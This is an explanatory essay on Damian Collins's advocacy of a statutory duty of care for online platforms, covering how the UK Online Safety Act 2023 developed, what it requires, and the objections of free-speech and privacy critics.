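# Damian Collins on a duty of care for online platforms, and his free-speech critics

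## What is a duty of care for online platforms, and what was Damian Collins's part in it?

A duty of care for online platforms legally requires a company to assess the risks its service creates for users and to take proportionate steps to reduce them. In the United Kingdom the idea shaped the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP from 2010 to 2024, became one of the main advocates of the duty of care in Parliament. He chaired the committee that examined the draft law and was the minister in charge of it for a few months. Free-speech and privacy organisations and some Conservative MPs opposed much of the scheme, and the dispute has continued since the Act was passed.

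### The model in workplace safety law

The phrase "duty of care" comes from the law of negligence, under which courts can make people pay for harm they should have foreseen and took too little care to avoid. Parliament added duties by statute where judge-made law seemed insufficient. Woods (2018), in *A proposal for harm reduction in social media*, pointed to the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which protects visitors to land and buildings, the Environmental Protection Act 1990 and, above all, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Lorna Woods, then professor of internet law at the University of Essex, developed the proposal to extend such duties to social media with William Perrin, a former government adviser who had helped to create Ofcom. They published it in early 2018 as a series of blog posts for Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation.

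The 1974 Act applies to almost all employers and contains few detailed instructions. Employers have to consider what could foreseeably hurt people at work, do what is reasonable about it, and answer to a regulator for the result. Perrin explained the history behind this to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill in September 2021 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Perrin said Britain had spent 150 years setting detailed rules under the Factory Acts, while people found ways around them and new dangers arose that no rule covered. Perrin said the low point was possibly Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery waste tip collapsed onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people.

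Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, applied this idea to websites by comparing a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, which are all privately owned places that the public uses and whose layout the owner controls. A social network's layout is its software, which the company chooses. The company also writes the terms of service and decides how much to spend on enforcing its rules. These choices encourage some kinds of behaviour and discourage others. Woods and Perrin argued that whoever makes them should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks.

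They borrowed the method from pollution control. The regulator consults users, campaigners and companies, then settles on a way to measure a given harm. The company measures the harm on its own service, draws up and funds a plan to reduce it, then measures again. If the harm does not fall, or the company refuses to co-operate, the regulator can impose penalties. How much a company has to do depends on the risk. A service popular with children needs more safeguards than a forum whose adult members have agreed to tolerate rough argument, and a small, low-risk company should not carry the burdens of a large one.

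Perrin gave the committee an example of the kind of risk they had in mind. Someone looks up information about suicide and finds a page that does not glorify it. The software then infers an interest in the subject and sends more of the same. Perrin said the harm often comes from that process rather than from any one piece of content.

### Why not a rulebook, or liability for each post?

Parliament could instead have written a fixed list of things platforms must and must not do. Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State who produced the government's 2019 White Paper on the subject, considered and rejected this option. He told peers in November 2026 that such a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. His remark is in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that the witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct.

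A general duty has the opposite weakness, because a company cannot easily tell in advance how much it must do to comply. The regulator addresses this by issuing codes of practice, which list measures a platform can take to meet its duties. Under the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*, a company could depart from a code if it could explain how its own method would achieve at least as much. In effect, the codes bring back detailed rules, but in a form the regulator can revise without a new Act of Parliament.

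That flexibility makes the scheme slow to implement. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith, a long-standing critic of the scheme, argues of the Act as it now stands that any structure requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years (Smith, 2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the work took 450 additional people, and a year and a half of writing codes before enforcement could begin in earnest (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

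The other alternative was to treat platforms as publishers and make them liable for each unlawful post. In 2019 the European Union's e-Commerce Directive still protected companies from liability for illegal material they hosted until they knew of it and had failed to remove it in good time. Woods and Perrin thought it fruitless to argue over whether to end that immunity, because rules about individual items are hard to apply at the scale of social media. Their regulator would have had no say over particular posts, and in Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to the DCMS Select Committee Interim Report* (2018) they wrote that it would not "be a censor". A platform with sound systems could therefore carry an unlawful post and still be meeting its duty, while one with careless systems could be in breach before anyone had identified an unlawful post.

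The lawyer Edina Harbinja of Aston University, who gave evidence alongside Perrin in 2021, rejected the comparison with workplaces, calling the analogy between tripping on a floor and speech on the internet "completely inadequate". Harbinja agreed that platforms needed legal obligations but wanted the Bill to use a different term, because "duty of care" already had an established meaning in case law and statute.

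The objection is about more than vocabulary. Mending a loose floorboard at work takes nothing from anyone, but removing a post that distresses one reader may deprive another of something valuable. Woods and Perrin conceded that their scheme could interfere with freedom of expression, but defended it by saying that it targeted no particular type of speech. That defence is only partly convincing, because their list of harms included emotional harm and harm to democracy, which a company can hardly measure without judging which posts cause them.

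### Collins's part

Collins pressed the case for regulation in Parliament, at first in a rather different form, but he did not devise the duty of care. Wright told the Lords committee that Woods and Perrin had persuaded him of it, and called Perrin one of its intellectual godfathers.

Collins chaired the House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport from October 2016 to November 2019. In September 2017 the committee opened an inquiry into disinformation, which grew to include Russian interference in elections and the misuse of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Woods and Perrin shared their work with Collins's office during 2018 and formally submitted it to the committee that November.

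The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its final report on 18 February 2019. According to the committee's summary, *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019), the MPs wanted an independent regulator, funded by a levy on technology companies, that could take legal action against companies that broke a compulsory code of ethics. The code would define harmful content, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the committee had likened it to the code that governs British broadcasting. Such a code is closer to a rulebook about content than to the 1974 Act. Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* lists two other parliamentary committees, but not Collins's, among the bodies that had recommended a duty of care by April 2019.

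Wright announced the White Paper to the Commons on 8 April 2019, accepting many of the committee's recommendations in it. Hansard's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) records a question that day from Collins, who was already working within the new model. He asked whether the regulator would be able to go into a company after a failure in the duty of care and find out why it had happened, who had known and when. Wright agreed that the regulator should be able to put specific questions to companies as well as collect their annual reports.

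In July 2021 Collins became chair of the Joint Committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft Bill. By then he was arguing that platforms should be held responsible above all for what their systems amplify. He was minister for technology and the digital economy, responsible for the Bill, from 8 July to 27 October 2022, under Boris Johnson and then Liz Truss. He lost his seat at the general election of July 2024. In November 2026 he gave evidence to the Lords committee, telling it that Ofcom was interpreting its powers too narrowly.

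| Date | Step | Collins's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Commons committee reports on disinformation | Chair of that committee |
| April 2019 | Government publishes the White Paper | Chair of the same committee |
| May 2021 | Government publishes the draft Bill | Backbench MP |
| December 2021 | Joint Committee reports on the draft | Chair of the Joint Committee |
| March 2022 | Government introduces the Bill | Backbench MP |
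| 26 October 2023 | Bill receives Royal Assent and becomes the Act | Backbench MP |
| March and July 2025 | Main duties come into force | Out of Parliament |

### What the Act requires

Woods and Perrin had wanted one overarching duty, but the government divided it up. The draft Bill contained separate duties for illegal content, content harmful to children and, in Clause 11, legal but harmful content seen by adults. A later government dropped the Clause 11 duty. Perrin guessed in 2021 that ministers had divided the duty to avoid overregulating the whole internet, and he thought this had made the Bill complex and left gaps. Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* reflects the duties that remained, requiring companies to "identify, mitigate and manage" the risks of harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity harmful to children.

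Each company must first assess how likely its service is to carry illegal content or help someone commit an offence, taking into account the role of its algorithms. It must then reduce the risk and have a system for taking illegal content down. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer distinguishes two levels of obligation. Companies must act proactively against priority illegal content, which is content that amounts to one of the offences the Act lists for first attention, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. They must remove other illegal content once they learn of it, through a user report or otherwise, provided the offence has an individual victim. Ofcom has been able to enforce these duties since 17 March 2025.

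The children's duties apply to any service that children are likely to use, and they cover material that is lawful for adults. Platforms must prevent children from seeing pornography and anything that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The requirement is looser for bullying, hateful abuse, serious violence and dangerous stunts, where access must be appropriate for the child's age. These duties took effect on 25 July 2025 and led to the age checks that many British users now encounter. Other parts of the Act have yet to take effect. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

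The Act covers search engines and any service on which users can post material or interact with one another, including social media, video-sharing sites, forums, dating apps, file storage and private messaging. It also covers foreign companies with a significant number of British users. Computer Weekly puts the total at more than 100,000 companies. The 2018 version of the proposal was far narrower. It covered social media services with over a million UK users, which a regulator would list.

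A company that fails in its duties faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face prosecution in some cases, for instance if they fail to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's requests for information. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a site, which can cut it off from the UK.

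The penalties have so far fallen mostly on small foreign services. In a typical case, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. By early October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, and two of the providers had paid a total of £135,000. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, gives these totals in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, and adds that Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order merely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths expects larger companies, which usually have assets in Britain, to be more likely to pay.

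### The critics

Opposition began with the White Paper. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, complained in *DCMS publishes White Paper on Internet Safety and Online Harm* that the government had not assessed the risk to free expression. Article 19, an international free-expression organisation, objected that a duty to prevent loosely defined harms would leave private companies to decide what people may say. Index on Censorship, founded in 1972 to publish banned writers, argued that whatever is legal to say should be legal to type. Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group best known for opposing surveillance, objected to both the pressure on lawful speech and the scanning of private messages. The best-known objector in the Commons was David Davis, a former cabinet minister from Collins's own Conservative Party, who warned that companies facing fines on this scale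 would remove too much.

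## Why does Collins want to regulate the system instead of the post?

Collins's case for a duty of care begins with how social media companies make their money. Collins (2022), in *2022 Speech on the Online Safety Bill*, set it out for the Commons on 5 December 2022, less than six weeks after he left ministerial office. "This is a systems Bill", he told MPs, because it was "principally regulating the algorithms and artificial intelligence that drive the recommendation tools". His reasoning runs as follows:

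1. Most platforms are advertising businesses, which earn money from the time people spend on them.
2. To keep people there longer and bring them back more often, the companies build a profile of each user and recommend content to match it.
3. A post that hardly anyone sees does little harm. A stream of similar posts, which the software keeps recommending to a vulnerable person, can do a great deal, even if each one is lawful.
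4. The company designs that process and profits from it.
5. A company should answer in law for the harm its own business activity causes.

Collins concludes that the law should hold the company responsible for its recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. Individual posts matter mainly as examples of what the system does.

His opponents largely accept this account of the business. At a hearing on 21 October 2021, Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, and Barbora Bukovská, a senior director at Article 19, criticised the draft Online Safety Bill but also blamed much of the trouble online on how platforms make money. The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) records their evidence.

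The claim that an obscure post does little harm is weaker, because it holds only for some harms. In his own speech, Collins welcomed a measure against people who seek out someone with epilepsy and send them flashing images to cause a seizure. A single message can do that without any recommender system. He also wanted Ofcom to be able to intervene over illegal activity on a platform of any size, which makes little sense if harm always needs a large audience. Amplification is a good reason to put extra duties on companies that amplify posts, but it cannot be the whole basis of an online safety law.

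MPs also used evidence that did not quite test Collins's claim, which is about what the software recommends unprompted. In a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* reproduces, the Liberal Democrat MP Munira Wilson described an experiment by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity. The charity created several fake Instagram profiles for children aged 14 to 17 and used them to search for "skinny". A warning appeared, but the top results included accounts promoting eating disorders and pages advertising appetite-suppressant sweets. That is a serious failing in a search tool, but to test Collins's claim, a researcher would need to compare what the recommender sends a user with what the same user would see without it, for instance in a feed that lists posts by date.

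Collins has compared platforms to several kinds of business, and the comparisons imply different laws. In Schillings' interview *What do Car Seat Belts and Instagram Have in Common?* (2023), he said that platforms behave like publishers because they select and promote content. But a newspaper publisher is liable for each article, and Woods and Perrin had thought that kind of liability unworkable for social media. His comparison with banks, made in the Commons, fits his argument better. If criminals launder money through a bank and the bank fails to flag it, the bank is responsible for its own failure to notice. Collins wanted each platform to have an accountable officer, as financial institutions do, whose job was to know what was going on. He said the people technology companies sent to parliamentary committees never seemed to be the ones who knew.

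### Freedom of speech and freedom of reach

Collins (2022) summed up the argument in *Proper regulation won't suppress freedom of speech online*, an article for the opinion website CapX: "Freedom of speech is not the same as freedom of reach". If a platform stops recommending a post but leaves it up, the author has still spoken. Collins wrote that people have no more right to demand amplification than to demand that a newspaper print their opinions.

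The comparison leaves out the regulator's role. An editor who turns down an article is making a private choice, whereas a platform that stops recommending a subject because a regulator might fine it is carrying out public policy. Nobody has a right to a place on the front page, but many people would object if a regulator told editors which lawful subjects to keep off it.

Carlo had made much the same objection at the October hearing, when Collins asked the witnesses whether platforms might stop amplifying harmful content instead of removing it. She said platforms already act as editors through their feeds and recommendations. She worried that the state would draw up categories of lawful speech for foreign companies to suppress, which would make that speech "semi-banned". Demotion is also harder to notice than removal, because an author can see that a post has gone but may never learn that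 the software has stopped showing it to people.

By the time of the CapX article, Collins had a partial answer. The Joint Committee had proposed basing the rules on existing criminal offences and on new ones recommended by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Platforms would have to remove content that breached the resulting codes, or at least stop their systems from promoting it. Few people would defend a right to have criminal racist abuse amplified. But under this proposal the slogan's distinction between speech and reach matters much less, since the law could require the platform to remove the abuse anyway. The distinction matters most for lawful material, which is where Carlo's objection is strongest.

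Carlo instead proposed banning microtargeted advertising, which companies aim at people using detailed data about them. She thought a ban would stop the "extremely harmful journeys" that users go on, without requiring anyone to list harmful kinds of speech. Collins replied that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's UpNext recommend ordinary posts and videos, not advertisements. Carlo answered that the companies collect the data to sell advertising, so restricting the collection would change the recommendations too. Collins thought they would still collect it to hold people's attention, but he agreed that both uses were a problem.

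Collins's first premise is that attention is worth money because advertisers pay for it. If so, a ban on targeted advertising would probably make profiling less profitable, but sites would still have an incentive to hold people's attention, because they can sell more untargeted advertisements the longer people stay.

Matthew d'Ancona, a journalist who had worked with Index on Censorship, doubted the principle for another reason. He said it would set a precedent "that you can say it, but you cannot have it said again and again", and that people would get around it with screenshots. This objection fails against regulating recommendations, because a company's software promoting a post is different from people choosing to repeat it. It is a stronger objection to limits on sharing, which the Joint Committee later proposed. D'Ancona still wanted the authorities to have the power to demand access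 to platforms' algorithms.

Richard Wilson, a professor of anthropology and law at the University of Connecticut, was the witness most sympathetic to the idea. He thought a government could at least insist that algorithms not promote harmful content. He cited Force v Facebook, an American case brought after a Hamas supporter killed Taylor Force in Israel in 2016. The court dismissed the claim. Judge Katzmann, dissenting, argued that the American law protecting platforms from liability for their users' content did not cover the algorithm.

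Bukovská agreed about transparency but warned that access might achieve little by itself. She said that French officials had spent several months inside Facebook and come away with "no idea what was happening". She wanted academics and other independent researchers to be able to audit the algorithms, alongside regulators. Article 19 also wanted to make the large companies separate hosting from content moderation, so that users could choose who filtered what they saw, and to make it easier for users to leave a platform without losing touch with their friends. Like Collins, Bukovská wanted to change the system, but she wanted to weaken the companies' hold over their users rather than supervise it, as his plan does.

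### The case of Molly Russell

Collins's main example in December 2022 was Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl whose death became central to the campaign for the Bill. He told MPs that the coroner had found that social media platforms contributed to her death. Her father, Ian Russell, had described how the police officers who reviewed what she had seen were not allowed to look at it alone and worked in short shifts. By contrast, Collins said, an algorithm had pushed the same material to Molly over a long period when she was by herself, probably late at night.

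If the law dealt with each post separately, a moderator or a court would have to decide whether each one was illegal. Collins said the existing offence of assisting suicide had such a high bar that it "almost means being present and part of the act". Posts that dwelt on despair would each have passed easily. Parliament could lower the bar, and Collins did want a new offence of systematically promoting such content, but a lower bar for every individual post would also threaten people who write about their own recovery.

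A law about ranking would allow posts about self-harm to stay up for people who looked for them, but the company could not let its software select them for a distressed teenager night after night. Someone would still have to decide which posts were about self-harm, but mistakes would do less damage, because a wrongly classified post would lose some of its audience but stay up.

A law about risk assessment would apply earlier, before anyone came to harm. The company would have to assess whether its recommender could send a depressed child a stream of this material, record its findings and act on them. The regulator could penalise a careless assessment without proving that any particular post had hurt anyone. There would also be a written record to request. Collins said that the family and the coroner had spent years trying to get information, and that the inquest started four months late because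 Meta, which owns Instagram, released thousands of pages so slowly.

The Act uses all three methods to some degree but relies heavily on the last, which depends on companies being candid about themselves. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) reported that no social media platform had rated itself high-risk for suicide, self-harm and depression content. Ofcom had found "notable issues" with many of the first assessments, and the charity complained that Ofcom had declined to act on them. The charity campaigns for tougher regulation, and some platforms may well have improved since Molly's death, but it is hard to believe that all of them deserve a lower rating.

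### What the Joint Committee proposed

The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021) tried to build this argument into the Bill. The UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022) reproduces the committee's recommendations with ministers' replies. The committee wanted each company to have systems for identifying the reasonably foreseeable risks of its platform's design, and to take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom would write a compulsory code on "safety by design", which means dealing with risks while building a product instead of after it has hurt someone. The Bill would list risky features, and Parliament could amend the list as technology changed.

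| Feature | Risk | Remedies the committee suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | "Rabbit holes" of similar content | Explain how recommendations work; let users adjust them or turn some off; mix in more varied content |
| Auto-play | Content keeps coming without the user choosing it | Limit auto-play and automatic recommendations |
| Links between platforms | Users move easily to a more dangerous service | Warn users before they follow a link; apply the same minimum standards for age checks |
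| Data collection and microtargeted advertising | Advertisers aim at people through their data | Set minimum standards of openness about advertisements |
| One-click sharing | Content spreads faster than anyone can check it | Slow sharing down; cap one-click shares; moderate large groups |
| Default location and photo settings | Abusers find their victims | Make strong privacy settings the default |

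Most of these remedies are content-neutral, so a company can apply them without deciding whether a post is harmful. That makes them the best answer to Carlo's worry about semi-banned speech. A cap on one-click sharing, for example, slows false and harmless posts equally. The committee had heard that making posts harder to share on Facebook would do as much to counter false information as the company's entire fact-checking programme. If that is even roughly right, much of the argument over who should judge the truth of posts was unnecessary. The drawback is that the cap also slows urgent and accurate news.

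The government replied that the risk-assessment duties already covered these features, because companies would have to consider their algorithms and "how easily, quickly and widely" content could spread. It rejected binding minimum standards on design as disproportionate for such a wide range of services. It also kept the codes of practice optional. Collins had wanted them to be mandatory, so that British law would set safety standards instead of what he called in CapX "terms of service written in Silicon Valley".

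The two sides were closer on audits. Collins opened a later hearing of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill by asking Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, about the regulator's powers to audit companies' systems as well as their content. The committee recommended that the largest and riskiest companies commission an independent audit of their algorithms' effects every year. Ministers instead gave Ofcom the power to carry out audits and to make a company pay for an expert's report, so audits happen only if Ofcom decides to use that power.

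The committee recommended that the Bill open with a list of objectives for Ofcom, including safety by design, the reduction of foreseeable risks and the protection of free expression, rather than simply restore the single overarching duty that Woods and Perrin had first proposed. The codes and the companies' obligations would follow from that list. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, said that much of this matched the "foundation" duty of care they had recently recommended. Ministers agreed with every objective but refused to restructure the Bill around them, arguing that this would "delegate unprecedented power to a regulator" and leave companies unsure what the law required. The Act keeps the separate duties, though its first section states that services should be safe by design.

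### Does the law regulate systems or content?

Carnegie UK Trust found a gap in the 2021 draft that was central to Collins's argument. It welcomed the requirement to assess systems, but noted that the safety duties applied only to content above a certain level of harm. One lawful post about self-harm might fall below that level. The platform's software could send a user many such posts, with serious results, and it was unclear whether the duties would ever apply. The trust gave a milder example from Twitter. Someone criticised Yorkshire Tea because its teabags had appeared in a photograph with the politician Rishi Sunak, and the company posted a witty reply. So many people shared the reply and tagged the critic that messages swamped the critic's account for a time. Hardly any of those messages would have counted as harmful on their own.

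Collins told Richard Wilson at the October hearing that a tight legal definition of the "systems effect" might prove as difficult as the government's attempt in the 1990s to define a rave. Wilson advised starting with material that was already illegal. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Safety by Design Workshop Report* (2021) made the related point that a standard for safe design is very hard to write into law until the harm it should prevent has been defined. One participant, Johnathon Purcell of the dating company Match, wanted the definition to recognise the cumulative harm a whole system causes.

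When the Bill reached the Commons, critics said that ministers had settled for regulating content. The campaign group Open Rights Group said in its briefing, *Online Safety Bill* (2022), that the Bill relied "largely on content removal and censorship". Lucy Powell, Labour's spokesperson on the subject, thought the Bill would have been stronger, and the worries about free speech smaller, if ministers had followed the Joint Committee's systems-based approach instead of a "content-driven one". Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) records Collins's answer in the same debate, on 19 April. He agreed that a law that ignored systems would fail, but said that this one covered them and that Ofcom could treat Facebook's news feed or TikTok's For You page as a risk if it recommended self-harm content to a teenage girl. Later, as the minister, he told Munira Wilson, who had asked for a Bill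 about harmful systems rather than harmful content, that systems were "entirely within the scope".

Both descriptions are accurate. A company has to examine its systems, as Collins said, and Ofcom can demand to know how they work, but the harms the company must look for come from a list of kinds of content. Collins's wording in April reflected this, since he wanted to forbid the active promotion of "regulated content". The law is much harder to apply to a recommender that makes people miserable with material outside the listed categories.

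That leaves a great deal to Ofcom, as Collins recognised when he said Parliament would have to make sure the regulator used its powers over algorithms. In a parliamentary debate in February 2025, Jeremy Wright told the UK government that Ofcom seemed reluctant to use its powers under the Act to tackle algorithms that keep children online for longer and lead them from innocent material to darker things. He cited its draft code on protecting children as evidence. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, however, Ofcom said one of its main aims was to change the part algorithms play in delivering harmful content to children. It also said it had collected about 70 risk assessments on illegal content from the services it considered most dangerous.

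## Does the duty of care lead platforms to remove lawful speech?

Ofcom does not rule on individual posts, so the companies decide which ones to remove. Critics of the duty of care predicted that this would lead companies to remove a great deal of lawful speech without anyone ordering them to.

The prediction that platforms will remove lawful speech starts from a loose definition of harm. The 2021 draft Bill covered content that might have, even indirectly, "a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities". Big Brother Watch (2021) told a Commons sub-committee that an offensive joke or the video of George Floyd's murder could meet this test. Moderators applying this definition can rarely be sure that an upsetting post falls outside it.

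Large fines make it more expensive for a company to keep a harmful post than to remove a harmless one. Index on Censorship's *Right to Type*, a report of June 2021, put the maximum penalty at $8.5 billion for Facebook and $18.2 billion for Google. A company that removes a harmless post usually risks no more than annoying a user. If keeping a harmful post cost nine times as much as removing a harmless one (an invented figure), a company would save money by removing every post with more than a one-in-ten chance of being harmful.

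Finally, there are too many posts for people to read, so software makes most of the judgements. Even an accurate filter can remove more lawful posts than unlawful ones, because so many more posts are lawful. In another invented example, 1 per cent of a million posts are unlawful, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 9,500 unlawful posts and 19,800 lawful ones.

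| | Unlawful posts | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Left up | 500 | 970,200 |

The filter classifies 98 per cent of posts correctly, yet two-thirds of its removals are mistakes. That share depends heavily on how common unlawful posts are. If they made up 10 per cent of the total, the same filter would make 95,000 correct removals and 18,000 wrong ones. A company can have people check what the filter flags.

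Filters make these mistakes with or without a duty of care. In 2016, years before Britain had an online safety law, Facebook deleted the famous "napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. But a legal duty may push companies to set their filters to remove more.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim about cost. Under Woods and Perrin's scheme, a company with good systems should not be penalised for missing a single post. Andy Burrows of the children's charity NSPCC relied on this in 2022 when he argued that Ofcom "will not be a censor", as the New Statesman reported. But a regulator has to judge a system partly by how much harmful material gets through, and missed posts tend to attract more attention than wrongly deleted ones. Platforms probably do face pressure to remove too much, though less than the maximum fine suggests.

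### Different objections to the same duty

Index objected to the duty of care itself. It said Woods and Perrin had based their proposal on the precautionary principle, under which a regulator acts on emerging evidence without waiting for scientific certainty. Index argued that since press licensing ended in 1695, people in England had been free to publish first and answer in court afterwards. It also thought the evidence of harm was poor. In one official survey, 61 per cent of adults reported a potentially harmful experience online in the past year, but the figure included experiences that were "mildly annoying". Index wanted Parliament to confine the Bill to illegal content.

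Big Brother Watch was more concerned about who would do the policing. Clause 11 required the largest platforms to say in their terms of service how they would deal with harmful content, and to apply those terms consistently. The state would therefore enforce rules that American companies had written. At the hearing of 21 October 2021, Silkie Carlo said Twitter had banned women for saying that men are not women. John Nicolson, an SNP member of the committee, answered that he could find hundreds of such posts still up. Carlo replied that enforcement had been erratic, which makes it a poor system for a regulator to support.

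Article 19 judged the Bill against international human rights law, which allows limits on speech only if they are proportionate and clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour. Barbora Bukovská of Article 19 told the committee that the Bill failed the clarity requirement. She also objected to the duties on illegal content, because she thought a court or another independent body should decide what was illegal. Deleting Clause 11 would not have resolved that objection or Article 19's complaint that the Bill left the platforms' business model alone.

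Index on Censorship's *Government's Online Safety Bill will be "catastrophic for ordinary people's freedom of speech"* (2021) reports that David Davis called the Bill a "Censor's Charter" at the launch of a campaign against it. He said lobby groups would push social networks to take down legal content that the groups considered politically incorrect. A year later, according to AllSides' *Flawed online safety bill is disaster for free speech, claim Tories*, he described the Bill's aims as well-intentioned but feared "the biggest accidental curtailment of free speech" in modern times.

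### Lawful posts that do harm together

At the October hearing of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, Collins raised the case that is hardest for these critics to answer (question 135). He asked about people "bombarded over a sustained period" with posts that were each lawful but harmful in combination. Enforcing the existing law more vigorously would not help in such a case, because no single post breaks the law.

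Carlo agreed that people had bad experiences online, but said it would get in the way of democracy if the law treated the sheer volume of criticism a public figure receives as a harm to prevent. Collins then asked how far companies were responsible for the environment they create, such as when a platform targets a young person with posts glamorising self-harm or extreme dieting. "They are responsible for it", Carlo said, but she warned against suppressing whole categories of material. Instagram's software had been searching for scars and deleting photographs of young people who had recovered from self-harm, even when their posts were about something else. It had also removed pictures of people with scars from gender reassignment surgery.

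The public figure in Carlo's example faces many people who each decide to write, so the example is not an argument against a law that covers only what the software selects. The deleted photographs are a harder problem for Collins, because software that demotes self-harm posts could mistake photographs of the same scars for such posts.

Other witnesses gave evidence that such software makes more mistakes about some people than others. Richard Wilson cited a study in which models for detecting hate speech were one and a half times more likely to flag tweets by African Americans. He also said that automated moderation had removed videos documenting war crimes in Syria. Software can therefore have a low error rate on average but a high one for a particular group, or for a subject on which the public badly needs evidence.

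### What Collins conceded

In December 2021 the Joint Committee recommended deleting Clause 11. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already done so, calling the duty an unjustifiable interference with free expression. Collins accepted the critics' main prediction about lawful speech between adults, explaining in CapX that the definition was unclear to users and platforms and could lead companies to remove legitimate content.

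The replacement tied platforms' duties to criminal offences, including new ones such as cyberflashing. It would automatically exempt news organisations, with a presumption that platforms would leave those organisations' content up. Collins also wanted the regulator to hold companies to account if they removed posts or accounts without clear grounds.

In February 2022, Big Brother Watch welcomed the deletion and a proposal for an ombudsman to hear users' appeals, but opposed any replacement that targeted lawful speech, directly or indirectly. It even objected to the committee's content-neutral plan to slow the spread of viral posts, an objection that seems too suspicious.

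The free-market Adam Smith Institute was harsher. In its *Response to Joint Committee on Draft Online Safety Bill report*, its head of research, Matthew Lesh, called the new approach "worrying" and predicted "trigger-happy censorship". He argued that companies would still face huge fines and still have to act on speech they merely had reasonable grounds to think unlawful.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2021) was more favourable, praising the shift from regulating content to regulating activity. But Full Fact, which publishes news itself, thought that if publishers needed special protection, the restrictions on everyone else went too far. This objection is strong because an exemption for publishers is necessary only if platforms are likely to remove lawful articles by mistake, and the same software would screen ordinary users' posts.

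Full Fact also doubted that platforms could apply a proposed offence of sending knowingly false messages to cause harm. Many other crimes also depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which software cannot determine from a post. Basing duties on criminal law does address much of Article 19's complaint about vagueness, because Parliament has to define each crime. The committee's plan would have reduced the range of speech at risk, but companies would still have had to make uncertain judgements about the speech it covered.

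### Collins defends the Bill as minister

The government rejected the advice to drop the adult duty altogether. The Bill it introduced in March 2022 kept a version in Clause 13, under which the Culture Secretary would list the categories of harmful content in later regulations. Companies could remove listed content, restrict access to it, limit its promotion, or recommend it. Toby Young, general secretary of the Free Speech Union, attacked the clause on the website ConservativeHome. He pointed out that companies had no option to do nothing, and found it "inconceivable" that Facebook would choose to recommend something the government had called harmful.

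Young also thought the Bill's protection for speech was weak. Companies only had to "have regard" to free expression, so Twitter could consider the implications of banning J. K. Rowling, ignore them and still comply. Even if the first list of harms was modest, a later minister could add to it.

Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, criticised the Online Safety Bill on 11 July 2022. According to Gilmour (2022), in *Conservative leadership candidate Kemi Badenoch won't support the Online Safety Bill*, she told a meeting that Parliament was "legislating for hurt feelings" and that she would not support the Bill "in its present form". When the government postponed the Bill's remaining stages until the autumn, she called the delay the right move. The Independent's *Nadine Dorries in spat with Kemi Badenoch* quotes her promise that as prime minister she would make sure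 the Bill did not overreach. She objected to this version of the Bill, but did not say that she opposed every online safety law.

Collins had been minister for four days when he answered the critics in the Commons on 12 July. In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, Collins (2022) told MPs, "The Bill does not require platforms to restrict legal speech." The adult duty only required companies to state their policies and keep to them. He presented amendments 70 and 71, which made clear that a company could allow any kind of legal content. This was very nearly the fifth option that Young had asked for, and Collins acknowledged that the earlier drafting had not been clear enough.

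He also introduced a new clause requiring companies to consider all the context reasonably available to them when deciding whether a post was illegal. Collins said this would discourage them from removing innocent posts by wrongly assuming a guilty state of mind, and from waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kirsty Blackman, an SNP member who had sat on the Bill's committee, complained that this was a major change and that nobody had consulted outside organisations about it.

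Collins was right about what the adult duty required, but his critics were mostly talking about incentives. A company may remove a post it could legally leave up if ministers have named that kind of post as a harm and Ofcom is monitoring the company.

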